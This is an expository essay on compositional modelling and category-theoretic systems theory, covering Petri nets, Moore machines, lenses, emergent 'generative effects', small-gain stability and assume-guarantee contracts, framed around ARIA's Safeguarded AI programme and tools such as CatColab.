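Pollard argues that for a complex system it is more efficient to combine behaviours already computed for the parts than to compute the behaviour of the whole directly, because the behaviours omit so much detail. But that detail may be needed by, for example, a hospital planner who wants to know how high an epidemic will peak, which a list of steady states does not include. The rate equations determine the peak, but finding it requires solving them for the joined system. The infection part alone ends with everybody infected, the recovery part alone ends with nobody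 infected, and adding those two curves does not give the SIR curve.

### Stock-and-flow diagrams

Epidemiologists also use *stock-and-flow diagrams*. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of infected people. A flow moves some of that quantity from one stock to another, at a rate given by any formula the modeller chooses. The formula can account for limited hospital capacity or people's growing caution as cases rise, both of which a simple mass-action term leaves out. These diagrams join by gluing, as Petri nets do.

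Baez's group builds epidemic models this way. Baez (2025) wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that the group uses his work on cospans for this, and that the same work helped inspire Myers's theory of systems. The group's earlier stock-and-flow software ran on CatLab. In Chaudhuri's March 2026 online discussion, *On composing morphisms of directed wiring diagrams*, Baez said that a newer program, CatColab, seemed to solve many of that software's problems, but he left open how far it could become the new platform for such work in epidemiology.

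Epidemiologists and mathematicians have improved these tools while using them to build models. Baez does not say that the tools have produced a better forecast or led to a decision by a health authority. Composition may save modellers a good deal of work. That would be reason enough to use it, but it would not be evidence that composed models predict outbreaks well.

### Machines that pass signals

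The second style of diagram suits systems with a clear direction of influence. Its basic part is the *Moore machine*, which has a set of states $Q$, a set of inputs $A$, a set of outputs $B$ and two functions:

$$u : A \times Q \to Q, \qquad r : Q \to B.$$

At each clock tick, the update $u$ takes the current input and state and gives the next state. The readout $r$ gives the output for each state. The pump with its switch is a Moore machine with two states, on and off. Its input is the reported water level, and its output is the flow it delivers. The update needs the state as well as the input because the pump stays in its current state when the level is between the two thresholds.

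To place such a machine inside a larger system, a modeller has to carry its outputs outward and bring inputs inward. A *lens* is a pair of functions that does both. If the larger system has inputs $A'$ and outputs $B'$, the lens consists of

$$f : B \to B', \qquad f^{\#} : A' \times B \to A.$$

The function $f$ computes the outer output from the inner one, and $f^{\#}$ computes the input to the inner machine. Because $f^{\#}$ can use the machine's output as well as the outside input, it allows feedback. When several machines are placed side by side, $A$ and $B$ contain combinations of all their inputs and outputs, and the lens is a complete wiring diagram. A Moore machine is also a lens, with the readout going outward and the update going inward, so software can use the same composition rule for machines and wiring.

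Libkind and Myers give the example of two counters. Each has the states 0 and 1 and outputs its current state. An input of 1 flips the state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. The wiring sends the outside input to the first counter and the first counter's output to the second. If the outside input is always 1, the pair counts from 0 to 3 in binary and then starts again. Its states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the second counter's state written first.

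Libkind and Myers call the result a counter modulo 4, but with this wiring it is one only while the input stays at 1. Suppose the input drops to 0 when the pair is at 01. The first counter stays at 1, its output keeps flipping the second, and the pair alternates between 01 and 11 although there is nothing to count. The cure is to multiply the second counter's input by the outside input:

$$f^{\#}(a, (b_1, b_2)) = (a,\; a\,b_1).$$

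The slip does not harm their theory, but it shows how easily a wiring error can go unnoticed. Both wirings are lenses between the same interfaces, so a type check would accept either.

With shared variables, connecting an ideal 12-volt cell to an ideal 9-volt cell gave a model with no behaviour. Moore machines avoid this problem because their readout depends only on the state. Every machine's output is available before any machine needs its next input, even if the wires form a loop, so any wiring with matching types gives a machine with a definite next state. But the modeller has to decide in advance which variables are inputs, and this can be awkward, as it was with Willems's welded masses.

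### Joining models and comparing them

Modellers also need to compare models, for example to check whether a simple model of a town fairly summarises a detailed one, or whether a recorded history is consistent with a model's laws. Libkind and Myers argue that earlier theories were not flexible enough in both comparing models and joining them. In the *operadic* approach, each wiring diagram is an operation that combines several systems into one, but the basic form of the approach provides no way to compare systems. One extension could compare only systems with identical interfaces. Another allowed the interfaces to differ, but required every interface to have separate inputs and outputs.

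The *double operadic theory of systems* uses a double category, a mathematical structure with two kinds of arrow. Horizontal arrows join systems through wiring diagrams, and vertical arrows are *maps*, which relate one system or interface to another. Squares between the arrows show which maps are compatible with which wiring. If each part of a model has a map to a simpler part, and these maps agree wherever the parts meet, the squares fit together into a map from the detailed whole to the simpler whole. Two teams can therefore simplify their parts separately and still know how the results are related.

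One of their maps goes from the SIR net to the SIS net and merges recovered people with susceptible ones. Every event in the SIR net has a counterpart in the SIS net. If no event in the SIS net can change the total population, for example, then none in the SIR net can either. Libkind and Myers say that the map retains the overall dynamics, which is too generous once the transitions have rates. Take a population that is half susceptible, a quarter infected and a quarter recovered:

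- The SIR model gives $dI/dt = 0.0375 - 0.0250 = 0.0125$ per day.
- The SIS model counts three quarters of the population as susceptible and gives $0.05625 - 0.02500 = 0.03125$ per day.

The simpler model is still useful for safety because it never predicts fewer infections than the SIR model when both start from the same point. But this follows from an inequality between the rates that the map of nets does not supply, since a comparison's guarantees depend on what its maps must preserve.

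Maps can also represent behaviour. Libkind and Myers define a timeline machine whose states are the whole numbers and which moves from $n$ to $n+1$ at every tick. A trajectory is a map from this machine to another. It assigns a state of the second machine to every tick, following that machine's update rule. A steady state is a map from a machine with one state. The two-hour cycle of the tank and pump, observed on the hour, is a map from a clock with two positions. Maps out of a system can certify its properties, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) links such certificates to contracts between parts.

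Libkind and Myers bring most of the systems in this field under three general constructions, which they call *doctrines*:

| Doctrine | How parts join | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Port-plugging | Exposed pieces of two diagrams become one piece | Petri nets, stock-and-flow diagrams, causal loop diagrams |
| Variable sharing | Exposed variables take equal values | Willems's behaviours, Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics |
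| Generalized Moore machines | Outputs supply inputs | Differential equations, automata, Markov decision processes with partial observation |

From some basic data, such as a category of diagrams and a choice of ports, a doctrine yields the systems, their wiring, their maps and the laws of composition, so mathematicians don't need to prove those laws again. Matteo Capucci, who helps develop the theory, wrote in a comment on Baez's post that much of the wider toolkit combines existing things, and that the innovation is mostly in doing all of it at once.

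In the conference slides *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers writes that the theory applies to any kind of system. This claim is about the form of the models. An epidemiologist's stock-and-flow diagram and a grid engineer's decision process may both satisfy the definition, but the two modellers can't connect them until someone constructs a translation and proves that it respects joining. The doctrines make some of these translations easier to construct.

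### Parts that keep different time

In a diagram of Moore machines, all the machines update at the same tick, and the outcome depends on this timing. With the original wiring and a steady input of 1, the two counters count up. If the first counter instead updates before the second receives its output, the pair counts down, going from 00 to 11, then 10, then 01 and back to 00.

Models from different fields seldom use the same time step. An epidemic model may update once a day and a power grid model once an hour. To connect them, a modeller can use the epidemic model's daily number of people at home for all 24 hours, but this flattens the morning and evening peaks in demand that matter most to the grid engineer. Warehouse models that update whenever an order arrives are even harder to connect, because they have no fixed time step and it may be unclear which of two events in different places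 comes first.

In the discussion that Chaudhuri started, David Corfield, who leads one of ARIA's theory projects, reported that the theory's developers were finding that the form in Libkind and Myers's paper works well when all parts share a global time, while a related form called algebras for double operads works better for distributed time. With distributed time, modellers have to specify the clocks and how they combine into new ones. Libkind and Myers conjecture that the two forms are equivalent under certain technical conditions, and leave a formal comparison to later work.

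The question is still open, and *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) is a recent paper on it. It also matters in practice for Safeguarded AI, because ARIA eventually wants to verify concurrent and distributed systems, whose parts do not run on a common clock.

### The theory and its software in October 2026

In November 2025, Baez described the state of the work in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a post on his blog Azimuth. Dalrymple's change of plan had cut most of the theory teams off from the main project and left them free to do as they liked. The work that remained was a software core for programming with category theory, the double operadic theory, and some example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were supposed to write a 300-page "thesis" on how it all works by September 2026. ARIA says its theory projects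 are meant to produce such a document, a single dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages, which the rest of the programme will use to write world models, specifications and proof certificates.

As of early October 2026, the dissertation does not seem to have appeared. In a Topos Institute seminar in late August, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, Nachmany (2026) still cited the 2025 paper for the theory. The talk was about attaching logical statements to systems, such as the statement that a machine has some state which a given input leaves unchanged. It used regular logic, which builds statements from "and" and "there exists". Regular logic has no "not" or "for all", and safety specifications often need both. A colleague was working on stronger logics.

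Nachmany's list of next steps included writing example certificates for particular Moore machines and showing that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property. If the theory still lacks examples this small, engineers are some way from using it to certify a power grid. The foundations are also still changing. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, offers a more general way to understand the 2025 construction.

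CatColab is an open-source modelling program from the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory. In *CatColab*, Patterson (2024) announced it as a way for people without mathematical training to build models in languages based on category theory. Version 0.4, released in January 2026, added new analyses for Petri nets and notebooks that support composition (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.4*, 2026). The institute announced version 0.5 in March and version 0.6 in June.

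CatColab's documentation page *Set-theoretic models of double theories* defines a language for differential equations in which each contribution adds a term such as $k\,x_1 x_2$ to a variable's rate of change. The infection and recovery terms of the SIR model fit this pattern, so CatColab can already be used to build and analyse small models from parts. In March 2026, however, Baez still listed CatColab's compatibility with the double operadic theory, in software as opposed to mathematics, as one of his group's big questions. The database that ARIA wants for storing models together with their proofs is a separate project.

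### What a type check can find

The ports in the epidemic example have no types, so the cospan does not prevent a modeller from gluing the infected population to the water in a tank. Giving each port a type prevents this if a junction may join only ports of the same type. In a diagram of machines, a wire may run from an output to an input only if the receiving machine accepts every value the output can take.

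Such checks can prevent serious errors. Suppose the recovery team reports a rate of 0.7 per week, or 0.1 per day. If the software treats 0.7 as a bare number, it computes $0.00297 - 0.00700 = -0.00403$, and a growing epidemic appears to be dying out. If the types include units, the software can reject the connection or convert the rate. It can also stop a modeller from connecting a share of the population to a head count. In a city of a million, putting head counts into $0.3SI$ would predict almost 3 billion new infections a day. That error is easy to notice without a type check, but the wrong recovery rate gives a believable answer.

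A type check can catch more mismatches when the types are more specific. The type "number of people at home" would cover both the epidemiologist's count and the grid engineer's, even though the two professions count students in dormitories differently. More specific types would reveal the difference, but the two models would then no longer connect without a converter, which might itself contain a mistake. Very specific types also make parts harder to reuse. A library could give susceptible and recovered people different types to prevent anyone from joining them by accident, but this would rule out the SIS model, which is the right one for gonorrhoea because people can catch it again.

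A part can have a valid type and still be false. If the team wrote an infection rate of 0.3 per day when the true rate is 0.6, the types would be the same, but the model would predict a first-day rise of 0.00197 when the real rise is 0.00494. The types also can't show whether infection depends on the product of S and I, which assumes that everybody mixes evenly. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system, which can find some of these errors. For example, daily case counts would fairly soon expose an infection rate that is wrong by a factor of two.

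A wrong connection can take much longer to find. If a modeller uses the SIR wiring for a disease that leaves no immunity, the model's first-day prediction is exactly right. After a week, only about 1.5 per cent of the population has recovered, and the SIR and SIS models' predictions of daily infections differ by less than 3 per cent. Ordinary errors in counting cases would hide that difference. It becomes plain only after much of the population has had the disease.

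## Behaviour of the whole that the parts do not show

Even when modellers connect a system's parts correctly and give each part its true law, they may be unable to predict the behaviour of the whole from their records of the parts. The test records of the tank and the pump, for example, were accurate but did not show the two-hour cycle. Engineers often have to work from such summaries because the full laws can be long, secret or hard to solve.

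### Joining first or observing first

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, give a general account of how a whole can show behaviour that its parts do not. They start with a set of systems and an operation $\vee$ that joins any two of them. The order of joining makes no difference, and joining a system to itself changes nothing. A system $s$ is part of $s'$, written $s \le s'$, if joining it to $s'$ leaves $s'$ unchanged ($s \vee s' = s'$).

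An observer sees only some feature $\phi(s)$ of each system, and features can combine too. Adam and Dahleh call $\phi$ a *veil* if it meets two conditions. A larger system must show at least as much as a smaller one, so $s \le s'$ implies $\phi(s) \le \phi(s')$. And for every feature there must be a smallest system that shows at least that much. The veil sustains *generative effects* if, for some pair of systems,

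$$\phi(s \vee s') \ne \phi(s) \vee \phi(s').$$

Joining systems and observing the result always shows everything obtained by observing each system separately and combining the observations, and it can show more. This is because a larger system never shows less than its parts.

One of their examples uses Willems's behaviours. Suppose a factory is either open ($a$) or shut ($b$), and its supplier is either open (1) or shut (2). The factory is open exactly when the supplier is, which gives the behaviour $M = \{(a,1), (b,2)\}$. A new regulation then requires the supplier to stay open and doesn't mention the factory, so it allows $C = \{(a,1), (b,1)\}$. The observer can see only the factory:

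- Observing $M$ gives $\{a,b\}$, and so does observing $C$. Combining the two observations leaves $\{a,b\}$.
- Joining first gives $M \cap C = \{(a,1)\}$. Observing that gives $\{a\}$.

The regulation has removed one of the factory's two options by way of a supplier that the observer can't see.

Here, joining the parts adds laws, so the observer misses a prohibition. The estimate $\{a,b\}$ is an over-approximation, since it includes everything the factory can do. A proof that neither option causes harm would still be sound. But an emergency plan that relies on shutting the factory would fail, because that option no longer exists.

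### A cascade in three steps

Observations of the parts can also understate the danger in the whole. In Adam and Dahleh's model of contagion, each node of a network has a threshold $k$. All nodes start white, and a node turns black permanently once at least $k$ of its neighbours are black. A node with threshold 0 turns black even if none of its neighbours are. Joining two systems gives each node the lower of its thresholds in the two.

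Take three nodes, each linked to the other two. A threshold of 3 then means that a node never turns black, because it has only two neighbours. These thresholds produce the cascade that Adam and Dahleh describe:

| Node | System A | System B | A and B joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Nothing happens in system A, because no node starts the process. In system B the left node turns black, but the process stops there because the middle node needs two black neighbours. An observer who records only the final black nodes gets the empty set for A and the left node for B, and so predicts one black node for the joined system.

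In the joined system, all three nodes turn black. The left node turns first, under B's rule. The right node now has one black neighbour, which is enough under A's rule. The middle node then has two, which is enough under B's rule. If the nodes were banks and black meant failure, the records would predict one failure when all three banks would fail, so a verifier that relied on these records could certify a banking system that was about to collapse.

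This simple version of the theory does not fit every model. It assumes that joining a system to itself changes nothing, which suits laws and thresholds, but gluing the infection part of an epidemic model to a copy of itself doubles the infection rate. Adam and Dahleh have a more general theory, in which the systems need not all belong to one fixed universe, but most of this paper uses the simple version.

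### Is emergence the opposite of compositionality?

Jules Hedges, who helped develop compositional game theory, argued in a blog post that emergent effects are the opposite of compositionality. His description fits the cascade well. It also fits the instability that feedback between two stable machines can cause, and games whose equilibria depend on the context in which people play them.

In Adam and Dahleh's theory, however, generative effects depend on the observer's choice of veil. Someone who observes everything about a system finds none, and neither does someone who observes nothing. If neither of two systems is part of the other, there is always a veil that makes joining them look surprising, such as one that shows only whether a system contains both. We therefore can't call a system emergent without saying what we are observing.

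The word "opposite" is also a little too strong if emergence means that joining adds something. The two warehouses were controllable until a contract tied their shipments together. If a further law closes both warehouses, only one trajectory remains, and the system is trivially controllable again. So a system can lose controllability and then regain it as laws accumulate. Controllability is not compositional, but it breaks the first condition on a veil, so Adam and Dahleh's theory does not cover it.

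### Paths that cross the boundary several times

Category theory has another way to describe such gaps. An ordinary functor respects joining exactly, but a *lax* functor promises less. If the behaviours are relations between inputs and outputs, and $P(f)\,;P(g)$ means following the relation for part $f$ and then the one for part $g$, a lax functor $P$ guarantees only that

$$P(f)\,;P(g) \subseteq P(f\,;g).$$

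Everything that the parts' records imply is true of the whole, but the whole may do more.

*Open Petri Nets* (Baez and Master, 2018) proves that reachability works this way. Its Petri nets have *places*, which correspond to the species of the epidemic model and hold whole numbers of tokens. The reachability relation of an open net pairs each arrangement of tokens at the inputs with the arrangements that can result at the outputs, with no tokens left over elsewhere.

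In their example, two nets $P$ and $Q$ share the places $B$, $C$ and $D$. Net $P$ can move a token from $A$ to $B$ and from $C$ to $D$. Net $Q$ can move one from $B$ to $C$ and from $D$ to $E$. When someone joins the nets, a token can travel the whole way:

$$A \xrightarrow{P} B \xrightarrow{Q} C \xrightarrow{P} D \xrightarrow{Q} E.$$

The separate relations do not show this route. Net $P$ turns $n$ tokens at its input $A$ into $n$ tokens at $B$. Net $Q$ must start with $n$ tokens at $D$ to deliver $n$ tokens to its output $E$. The two relations agree only when $n = 0$, so their composite is $\{(0,0)\}$, but the relation for the joined net contains $(n,n)$ for every $n$.

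Suppose the tokens are intruders in a computer network, $A$ is an office laptop and $E$ controls a valve in a chemical plant. The office's security team finds that an intruder on the laptop can get only as far as $B$. The plant's team finds that an intruder can reach the valve only from $D$. Both findings are correct for the links that each team manages, but together they wrongly suggest that an intruder on the laptop cannot reach the valve. Baez and Master describe the composite relation as an approximation "from below", which means it can omit routes that exist in the whole network. For safety, this is worse than including routes that do not exist.

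A feedback loop could run through models of different subjects without appearing in any one of them. A blackout in a heatwave might send people to crowded cooling centres, where more of them catch a disease. A week later, more people might be at home ill, which would raise demand on the grid again. If the epidemiologist and the grid engineer each record only one pass through their own model, neither record shows the loop.

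Baez and Master conjecture that reachability composes exactly for *one-way* nets, in which no transition puts a token back into an input or takes one out of an output. The conjecture is plausible because tokens can't return to the first net, so all its transitions could fire before any in the second. But the condition rules out any pair of parts that exchange something in both directions.

### Two ways to fall short

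Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023) classify these gaps in *Obstructions to Compositionality*. They compare what the parts' records imply with what is true of the whole. The whole may have features that the records do not produce, or different pairs of records may produce the same feature of the whole. For each of these failures they define an ordered set of obstructions, called a *homotopy poset*. Removing one obstruction also removes those below it in the order. If both sets are trivial, the records and the whole determine each other.

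Their graph example has a route that zigzags between two parts, much like the one in Baez and Master's nets. The records omit one connection, so there is exactly one obstruction. The obstruction disappears if the modeller merges two of the boundary points in one of the graphs.

Their other example comes from quantum mechanics, where both failures occur. Two particles can be in an *entangled* state, which no pair of separate states describes, and each such state is an obstruction of the first sort. The second sort occurs because different pairs of vectors can give the same joint vector, as when one particle's vector is doubled and the other's is halved. Physicists welcome the failure of compositionality in entanglement because it is useful in quantum computing.

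Both failures would matter to an auditor of world models. A missing feature might be a hazard. Ambiguity makes errors hard to trace, just as we can't tell from a measurement of 100 ohms across two resistors in series whether they are 50 and 50 or 40 and 60. But calculating the obstructions requires knowing the behaviour of the whole, so the classification can be used to diagnose a gap but not to predict one from the parts. Puca and colleagues acknowledge that their greatest challenge is moving beyond proof-of-concept examples.

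### What a richer interface costs

The natural reply to all these examples is that the observer recorded too little. The computer scientist Samson Abramsky holds that meaning becomes compositional once it has the right parameters. In the contagion model, the missing parameter is what happens outside each system. Let $f(X)$ be the final set of black nodes when outside events turn the nodes in $X$ black. With L, M and R for the left, middle and right nodes, these functions give

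$$f_B(\varnothing) = \{L\}, \qquad f_A(\{L\}) = \{L,R\}, \qquad f_B(\{L,R\}) = \{L,M,R\}.$$

Applying the two functions in turn until nothing changes gives the full cascade, and nobody has to look up a threshold.

So the reply works here, but it requires a larger record. Each function needs an answer for each of the eight sets of nodes, where the old record had only one answer. In a system of 50 nodes, each function needs about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ answers, although a list of 50 thresholds and the links between nodes contains the same information. Recording more can always restore compositionality, because in the worst case we can record the entire system. That makes Abramsky's claim hard to refute, and it leaves open the practical question of whether some record is both sufficient and much smaller than the system.

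Baez and Master's nets show that a description that composes exactly can still take a lot of computation to use. Baez and Master define a second semantics for open nets that keeps every process a net can carry out, including the moves from $B$ to $C$ and from $C$ to $D$, and they prove that it composes exactly. But it contains every transition of the original net and every way of combining them, so it leaves out no detail, and someone who wants to know whether a dangerous arrangement is reachable still has to search it. Baez and Master report that Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that deciding reachability needs at least exponential space in general.

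A smaller record can be enough when the parts meet at only a few points. Suppose a contagion system has 50 nodes but shares only three with its neighbour, and its rules refer only to its own nodes. The record then needs eight entries, one for each set of shared nodes that outside events could turn black, and each entry lists the shared nodes that end up black as a result. In the network with the intruders, each team would need to report every route between shared machines, so the office team would have to disclose the link from $C$ to $D$. This would be enough for a single intruder moving from machine to machine. Petri nets in general need more, because a net may hold some tokens inside while others travel out and come back.

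Adam and Dahleh look for such a compact record systematically. They ask whether joining two undirected graphs creates a path between two given nodes. Suppose graph $G$ has only the edge $a$–$b$ and graph $H$ only the edge $b$–$c$. They treat the nodes as independent vectors and turn each edge into a difference. $G$ then gives the space $I_G$ of all multiples of $a-b$, and $H$ gives the space $I_H$ of all multiples of $b-c$. A graph has a path from $a$ to $c$ exactly when its space contains $a-c$. Neither $I_G$ nor $I_H$ contains it, but the joined graph's space does, because $(a-b)+(b-c) = a-c$, so the joined graph has a path.

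The aim is to find this out from information about the separate graphs. Let $\langle a,c\rangle$ be the space spanned by $a$ and $c$. If neither graph has a path of its own, joining them creates one exactly when

$$(I_G + \langle a,c\rangle) \cap (I_H + \langle a,c\rangle) \quad\text{and}\quad (I_G \cap I_H) + \langle a,c\rangle$$

have different dimensions. Here the dimensions are 3 and 2, so there is a path. If $H$ had the edge $a$–$b$ instead, both would be 3 and there would be none. Adam and Dahleh derive the test from *exact sequences*, chains of linear maps in which the outputs of each map are exactly the inputs that the next map sends to zero. Observing joined systems through a veil breaks such a chain, and their extra data repair it.

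When the graphs share only some of their nodes, the calculation needs only the shared ones. In one run of the program, a 13-node graph and a 17-node graph share five nodes. Neither graph has a path between the chosen endpoints, but the joined graph has a path that crosses between the two graphs three times. The program detects this path by comparing dimensions within a five-dimensional space. If one team revises its graph, the other team's contribution stays the same.

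This success depends on the question. Much of a graph's detail has no bearing on whether an undirected path exists. Adam and Dahleh point out that in other cases almost everything the veil conceals can affect the answer, and then the extra data come close to being the whole system. An interface like that saves no work, because auditors would have to read every part in full. A manufacturer could keep nothing secret, and almost any internal change would force other teams to redo their calculations.

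### Combining long-run behaviour

An *attractor* is a set of states that a system approaches from everywhere nearby and then stays in. Recent work on attractors shows that the more strongly systems are connected, the more a modeller has to record about them. A modeller might hope to simply combine lists of each part's attractors.

Wehbe (2026), in *Composition of attractor lattices*, starts with two systems that do not affect each other, $\dot{x} = x(1-x)$ and $\dot{y} = y(1-y)$. They could describe fish populations in two separate lakes, each measured as a share of what its lake can support. Each lake has two non-empty attractors, the full population $\{1\}$ and the whole range $[0,1]$. Pairing one from each lake gives four attractors for the combined system, but it also has a fifth, the set of states in which at least one lake is full. This is the union of two of the paired attractors,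 so a modeller can recover it by adding unions to the list. Wehbe attributes it to the interaction of the systems, although the equations contain no interaction.

*Compositionality of Global Dynamics in Product and Skew-Product Systems* (Kalies and Wehbe, 2026) proves that, for two uncoupled systems in continuous time, pairing their attractors and taking unions gives every attractor of the combined system. In discrete time this can fail. The paper's counterexample uses two copies of the rule $x_{n+1} = -\tanh(2x_n)$, each of which settles into alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. The combined system has one attractor in which both copies have the same sign at every step and another in which they have opposite signs. Pairing the copies' separate attractors gives neither, because those attractors describe only how each copy alternates, not whether the signs match.

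The relative timing of separate cycles could matter to an engineer. Suppose two pumps each run every other minute and draw 10 kilowatts while running. If they run in the same minutes, the peak load is 20 kilowatts, and if they take turns, it is 10. The pumps are not connected and each one's cycle is fully described, but the peak depends on their relative timing. In continuous time, a small disturbance can shift one uncoupled cycle relative to another by any amount, so the pair does not tend toward any particular timing.

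When one system drives another, Kalies and Wehbe need to know how the driven system's attractors vary continuously with the driver's state, at least near the driver's own attractor. A single list of the driven system's attractors is not enough. They then prove that the joined system has a corresponding attractor if the driver changes slowly enough. A fast driver might push the driven system away from its attractor before it could settle. How slowly the driver must change depends on the particular systems and is not given by the lists of attractors.

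This is still useful, because finding attractors for each part separately could take much less computation than searching all the combined states at once. Kalies and Wehbe leave those computations to future work. Their results are also limited to influence in one direction, so they don't cover even the small waterworks system, where the pump raises the float and the float stops the pump.

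## Whether safety guarantees for parts combine

Feedback between parts is also the main obstacle to combining their safety guarantees. Suppose $x$ and $y$ measure how far two machines are from normal operation, and each machine disturbs the other with strength $k$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + ky, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + kx.$$

If engineers test either machine while the other stays at zero, any disturbance shrinks by 63 per cent in each unit of time, so both makers can truthfully promise that their machine is stable.

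Adding the two equations shows that $x+y$ changes at the rate $-1+k$, and subtracting them shows that $x-y$ changes at the rate $-1-k$. These rates are the eigenvalues of the joined system, which is stable if both are negative. At $k=0.5$ they are −0.5 and −1.5, so every disturbance dies out. At $k=2$ they are 1 and −3, so two machines that both start one unit away from normal in the same direction are each about 20 units away after three units of time.

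### The small-gain condition

If $y$ stays at a fixed value, $x$ settles at $ky$, so engineers call $k$ the machine's *gain*. Each trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by $k^2$, so the disturbance dies out if $k^2$ is less than 1. If the two machines have positive gains $a$ and $b$, the eigenvalues are $-1 \pm \sqrt{ab}$, and the pair is stable exactly when $ab < 1$. Gains of 4 and 0.2 are therefore safe together, while gains of 1.1 and 1.1 are not. A regulator could require every gain to be below 1, but this would forbid many safe pairs.

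In 1966, George Zames proved a general small-gain theorem that covers both linear and nonlinear systems but describes each system's gain by a single number. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved a version in which each gain is a function of the disturbance's size. It requires that applying one gain function and then the other always gives a smaller value than the starting one. Suppose two machines form a loop, where the first outputs at most half the disturbance it receives and the second at most the square. A disturbance of size 2 entering the first machine comes back no larger than 1, but one of size 6 may come back as 9. The loop meets the condition only for disturbances smaller than 4, a limit that neither machine's maker could have worked out alone. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) covers later versions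 for whole networks, including those with infinitely many components.

Safe systems can also fail small-gain conditions, because these conditions depend only on the size of a response, not its direction. With gains of 2 and −2, the second machine counteracts the first. The eigenvalues are $-1 \pm 2i$, so disturbances oscillate and die out, even though the product of the gains' sizes is 4.

### Contracts for parts and for wiring

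Engineers also want to guarantee properties other than stability. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed a more general method, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, for checking programs module by module. Each part has an assume-guarantee contract, which states that the part will behave in a specified way if its inputs satisfy a stated assumption.

Capucci and Myers, in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work this out for Moore machines. Recall that such a machine has an update $u$, which takes an input $a$ and a state $q$ to the next state, and a readout $r$, which gives the output. Its contract uses three conditions: $\varphi$ picks out the safe states, $\alpha$ the inputs that the contract assumes, and $\gamma$ the outputs that it guarantees. A machine has a valid certificate if

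$$\varphi(q) \text{ and } \alpha(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(u(a,q)), \qquad\qquad \varphi(q) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(r(q)).$$

The first line of reasoning shows that a machine in a safe state will still be in one at the next tick, as long as its input meets the assumption. The second shows that a machine in a safe state gives an output that meets the guarantee.

The wiring needs a certificate too. It is a lens, with a function $f$ that computes the outer output and a function $f^{\#}$ that computes the inputs to the parts. Let $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ now stand for the assumptions and guarantees of all the parts together, and $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ for those of the joined system. The wiring has to satisfy

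$$\gamma(b) \text{ and } \alpha'(a') \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(f^{\#}(a',b)), \qquad\qquad \gamma(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma'(f(b)).$$

The parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world must together imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole.

If all the parts and the wiring have certificates, so does the joined system. When every part is in a safe state, the parts' outputs meet their guarantees. If the outside input also meets $\alpha'$, the wiring condition ensures that each part's input meets its assumption. Each part is then safe at the next tick, and the same argument applies to every tick after that. Because the wiring conditions don't depend on the parts' internal states, an engineer can replace one part with another that has the same contract without rechecking anything else.

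To check the contracts for the feedback pair, suppose the machines update every half unit of time, so that the next value of $x$ is $0.5x + 0.5ky$, and likewise for $y$. At $k=0.5$, each maker can guarantee that its machine's disturbance stays at or below 1 as long as the other's does, because the next value is then at most $0.5+0.25=0.75$. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, so the contracts combine.

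At $k=2$ the same contract would be false, because the next value could reach 1.5. Each maker could still truthfully guarantee a disturbance of at most 1 if the other machine's is at most 0.5, but the wiring check would fail because a guarantee of at most 1 does not satisfy an assumption of at most 0.5. Other limits $X$ and $Y$ don't help, because the contracts need $kY \le X$ and $kX \le Y$, which is possible only if $k \le 1$. For this pair, finding contracts that fit together amounts to passing the small-gain test.

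Some safe systems have no such contracts. The waterworks tank has its rim at 2.25 metres and never overflows, because the level never passes 2.2 metres. But the rule treats the whole as safe whenever each part is in a safe state. The tank's safe states must include a level of 2.2 metres, since the water gets there, and the pump's must include running, since it has to run sometimes. If the pump were running with the level at 2.2 metres and the taps closed, the tank would overflow in a minute and a half. This combination never occurs, but ruling it out requires a condition on the tank and the pump together.

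A contract for the tank could assume that no water flows in when the level is above 2 metres. The pump cannot meet that assumption, because it may run for six minutes after the signal. Engineers could verify the pump and tank as one part, but this loses some of the benefit of dividing the system. Verifying them separately may require changing the design, for example by adding a valve that closes the tank's inlet at 2 metres, so that the tank's safety no longer depends on when the pump stops.

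### Circular assumptions

In the feedback pair, each maker's promise depends on the other's. In ordinary logic, "A holds if B does" and "B holds if A does" don't prove A or B, since A and B could both be false.

Two Moore machines can both be shown to stay within their limits even if each machine's guarantee assumes that the other stays within its own. The reasoning isn't circular, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. If both machines start within their limits, their first outputs satisfy both assumptions, so both machines are within their limits at the next tick. The same argument applies at every later tick. The proof depends on a safe starting state, which must be checked separately.

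The argument fails for promises that something will happen eventually. Suppose two warehouses each promise to ship an order at some point, provided the other does so too. If neither ever ships, neither has broken its promise, because neither assumption came true. There is also no first moment at which either fails. Capucci and Myers avoid this problem by limiting their contracts to claims that a system stays within a set of safe states. They plan to extend the theory to a wider class of claims about whole histories, including claims that something eventually happens.

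### Lyapunov functions and slack

Differential equations have no discrete time steps, so engineers often prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling as the system runs, the system settles at its equilibrium. Engineers can check whether the number falls without solving the equations.

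An open system also receives inputs, which may push the number up. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag therefore introduced *input-to-state stability*. A system has this property if small inputs can keep it only a small distance from equilibrium, and if it returns to equilibrium when the inputs stop. In the version that Capucci and Myers use, a Lyapunov function $\varphi$ certifies this if

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} \;\le\; \alpha(a) - \varphi + \lambda(\varphi).$$

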